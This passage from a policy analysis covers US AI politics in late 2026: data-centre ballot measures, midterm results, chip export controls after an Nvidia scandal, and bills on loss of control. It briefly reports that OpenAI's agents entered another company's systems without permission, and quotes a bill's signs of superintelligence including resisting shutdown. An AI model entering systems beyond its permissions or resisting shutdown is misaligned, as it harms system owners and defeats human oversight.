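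Of the 27 measures, two in Illinois were non-binding. The other 25 included five complete bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums in Maine. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) explains that many of the measures apply only to data centers above a threshold, typically 25 megawatts of electricity, and that state law may protect projects already approved. The vote was also concentrated in Ohio, which held 21 of the 41 contests.

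These votes fit the opposition version of the claim better than anything Congress did. Data Center Resistance, a campaign group with reason to stress the gap, said that companies and their allies outspent the local campaigns by about 100 to 1. Even if the true ratio was much lower, voters imposed binding limits that a rich industry did not want. They could do so because a ballot measure bypasses the legislators whom companies usually lobby. But the measures regulate land, power and water, and do not affect how a developer trains or tests a model that it runs elsewhere.

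### Whether AI decided the election

Democrats won the Senate by 56 seats to 44 and took at least 259 of the 435 House seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Several candidates had made data centres a main campaign issue. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa beat Governor Greg Abbott, who had called his state the future "epicenter of AI development" and then announced a halt to new permits. Annie Andrews, who won a Senate seat in South Carolina, called her opponent "Data Center Darline" in advertisements.

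Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) tried to measure the effect by scoring members of Congress from AI sceptic to AI booster. Of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost by the next day, 13 (87%) were boosters. That proves little without the share of boosters among Republicans who won. If 87% of all House Republicans in close districts were boosters, the losers would be no different from the rest. Newsweek's Senate figure of 60% is wrong, because only two of the five defeated Republicans had booster scores. The third it counted, Darline Graham, had received a lot of AI money but did not have a booster score.

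The survey in The Conversation gives somewhat stronger evidence. Opponents of data centres were more likely to intend to vote Democratic even after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. But some people may have turned against data centres because the Democrats they already supported had done so. CBS News also found that most Republicans opposed a data centre in their area, but they still mostly voted Republican. Some Republican candidates probably lost votes over data centres, but the swing was so large, and other issues so prominent, that Democrats would very likely have won the House anyway.

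Politicians can react without knowing the true effect. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats who took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia included tough positions on data centres in their platforms. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill introduced in September that would, among other things, protect electricity customers from data-centre costs.

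### Chip exports and the Nvidia scandal

The federal measures that came closest to becoming law were about selling chips to China. Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer in Singapore, already faced allegations that it had helped get restricted chips to China when the *New York Times* reported on 29 October that American intelligence officials had concluded that one of its former executives was a Chinese intelligence asset with close ties to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Huang resigned on 12 November, and the board reinstated him 11 days later after Trump lobbied it.

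On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule that *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the first policy response to the scandal. Chinese companies had been renting computing power from data centres abroad that used chips the companies could not buy. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that rents more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. The rule also cancelled a Biden administration control on exporting the weights of advanced models, which Trump's officials had already said they would not enforce.

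The rule took effect on 19 November and, like the controls of October 2022, did not need a vote in Congress. The scandal probably affected its timing more than its contents, since 18 days is very little time to design such complex controls.

Congress was working on three bills of its own. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported in July that they were on their way into the annual defence bill, more than three months before the scandal. According to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, they would do the following:

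- The **AI Overwatch Act** would block sales of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell line to China for at least 18 months, and limit remote access to them.
- The **Chip Security Act** would require exported chips to have a location tracker or a system for monitoring inventory.
- The **Match Act** would restrict sales of the machines that make advanced chips.

On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval the bills needed, shortly before his committee questioned Huang in a televised hearing. The defence bill had not passed by the next day, but Congress has passed one every year for half a century.

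A year earlier Nvidia had led a successful campaign, with White House support, to remove a similar measure from the defence bill. The subject, the type of bill and the company were the same both times, which supports the view that attention weakens a company's influence. But other factors may also explain the different outcome. Republican leaders had just lost an election, Nvidia had told investors to expect no revenue from China, and the bills had gathered support before the scandal. Equipment makers also won a concession that lets them keep servicing restricted machines in China with American permission. And the attention was to spying and rivalry with China, so the case is not evidence that warnings about loss of control have the same effect.

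### What had become binding by early December

| Measure | First public text or announcement | Whom it binds or would bind | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department chip rule | November 2026 | Chip exporters | In force |
| Local limits on data centres | Mostly 2026 | Builders and local authorities | Voters approved 25 binding measures |
| California law on independent oversight | Probably February 2025 | AI developers or their auditors | Enacted, with faster implementation ordered |
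| Chip Security Act | May 2025 | Chip exporters | In the defence bill, not yet passed |
| AI Overwatch Act | December 2025 | Chip exporters | In the defence bill, not yet passed |
| Match Act | By July 2026 | Equipment makers | In the defence bill, not yet passed |
| FRONTIER Act | June or July 2026 | AI developers | Not passed, with a rewrite under way |
| AI Kill Switch Act | July 2026 | AI developers | Not passed |
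| Sanders-Casar ban | September 2026 | AI developers | In committee |
| White House accord | September 2026 | Six companies | Voluntary |
| Understanding with China | November 2026 | Neither government | Unwritten |

The Associated Press reported that in mid-September California Governor Newsom ordered officials to speed up a state law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies, but did not name the law. The description best fits SB 813, which state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in February 2025. The original bill would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers who volunteered, in return for some protection from lawsuits. The other candidate is AB 1405, a bill on registering AI auditors that Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced the same month. Both bills date from 17 months before the Hugging Face attack, and the events of 2026 sped up a rule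 that already existed.

Most measures in force or close to it by December already had a draft or a legal basis before July. The exceptions were some local measures, for which citizens collected signatures and did not have to persuade a legislature. No new federal duty to prevent loss of control had taken effect.

### The bills aimed at loss of control

The FRONTIER Act would give the government more power over unreleased models than the EU's AI Act or California's SB 53 does. The commerce secretary could suspend a company's development, deployment or internal use of a model that presented "an imminent catastrophic risk".

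After the election, Trahan began to rewrite the bill. According to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarise, the new version would override only less strict state laws. It would also add audits and disclosure for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him. The secret Congress argument predicts this kind of split. The bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties while it attracted little notice, but after the election a more confident majority had less reason to keep it acceptable to Republicans.

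The Sanders-Casar bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the development of advanced models until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written rules for them. Landes reports that the pause would cover systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, the level above which the EU allows development but requires extra testing. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

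The bill's definition of superintelligence may be hard to apply. The Associated Press describes it as covering systems that exceed human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Crowell & Moring list more specific signs, including the ability to speed up AI research, to enter secured systems without permission, and to keep running when someone tries to shut the system down. If any one of these were enough, the ban could cover existing models, since OpenAI's agents entered another company's systems in July. Leicht expects this kind of imprecision from a heated debate, but the sponsors announced the bill before the election and drew on ideas that campaigners were already promoting.

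Yassamin Ansari, a House Democrat, argued after the election that Congress should pass a pause and a ban before the new year. Landes replied that people who vote against a data centre are deciding on permits and costs, which gives legislators a reason to regulate siting and electricity but not necessarily to ban a type of model. The survey answers support him. They also suggest that campaigners could act as Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs and attach safety duties to a popular data centre law.

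### What the new Congress could pass

Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, but their majorities will be too small to make law alone. They would usually need four Republican senators to reach 60 votes. To override a presidential veto, they would need two thirds of each chamber (67 senators and 290 House members if everyone votes), including 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives, depending on the last undecided seats.

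Members have also begun to compete over who will handle AI. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely Speaker, had not ruled out a special House panel on AI, but Semafor reported that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own authority. Baumgartner and Jones would expect such disputes when an issue spreads beyond the specialists who usually handle it, and the disputes can slow a bill even when most members want one. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus on AI safety, which plans to help write bills and to brief Congress quickly after incidents.

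Trump's position may have softened a little. After the Shenzhen summit, he told Fox News that he was open to "reasonable" regulation, though not if it destroyed "trillions of dollars of value", and that he and Xi would work on it together. On the same trip, he had opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Given both statements, he could sign a modest bill on incident reporting or electricity costs but veto a pause.
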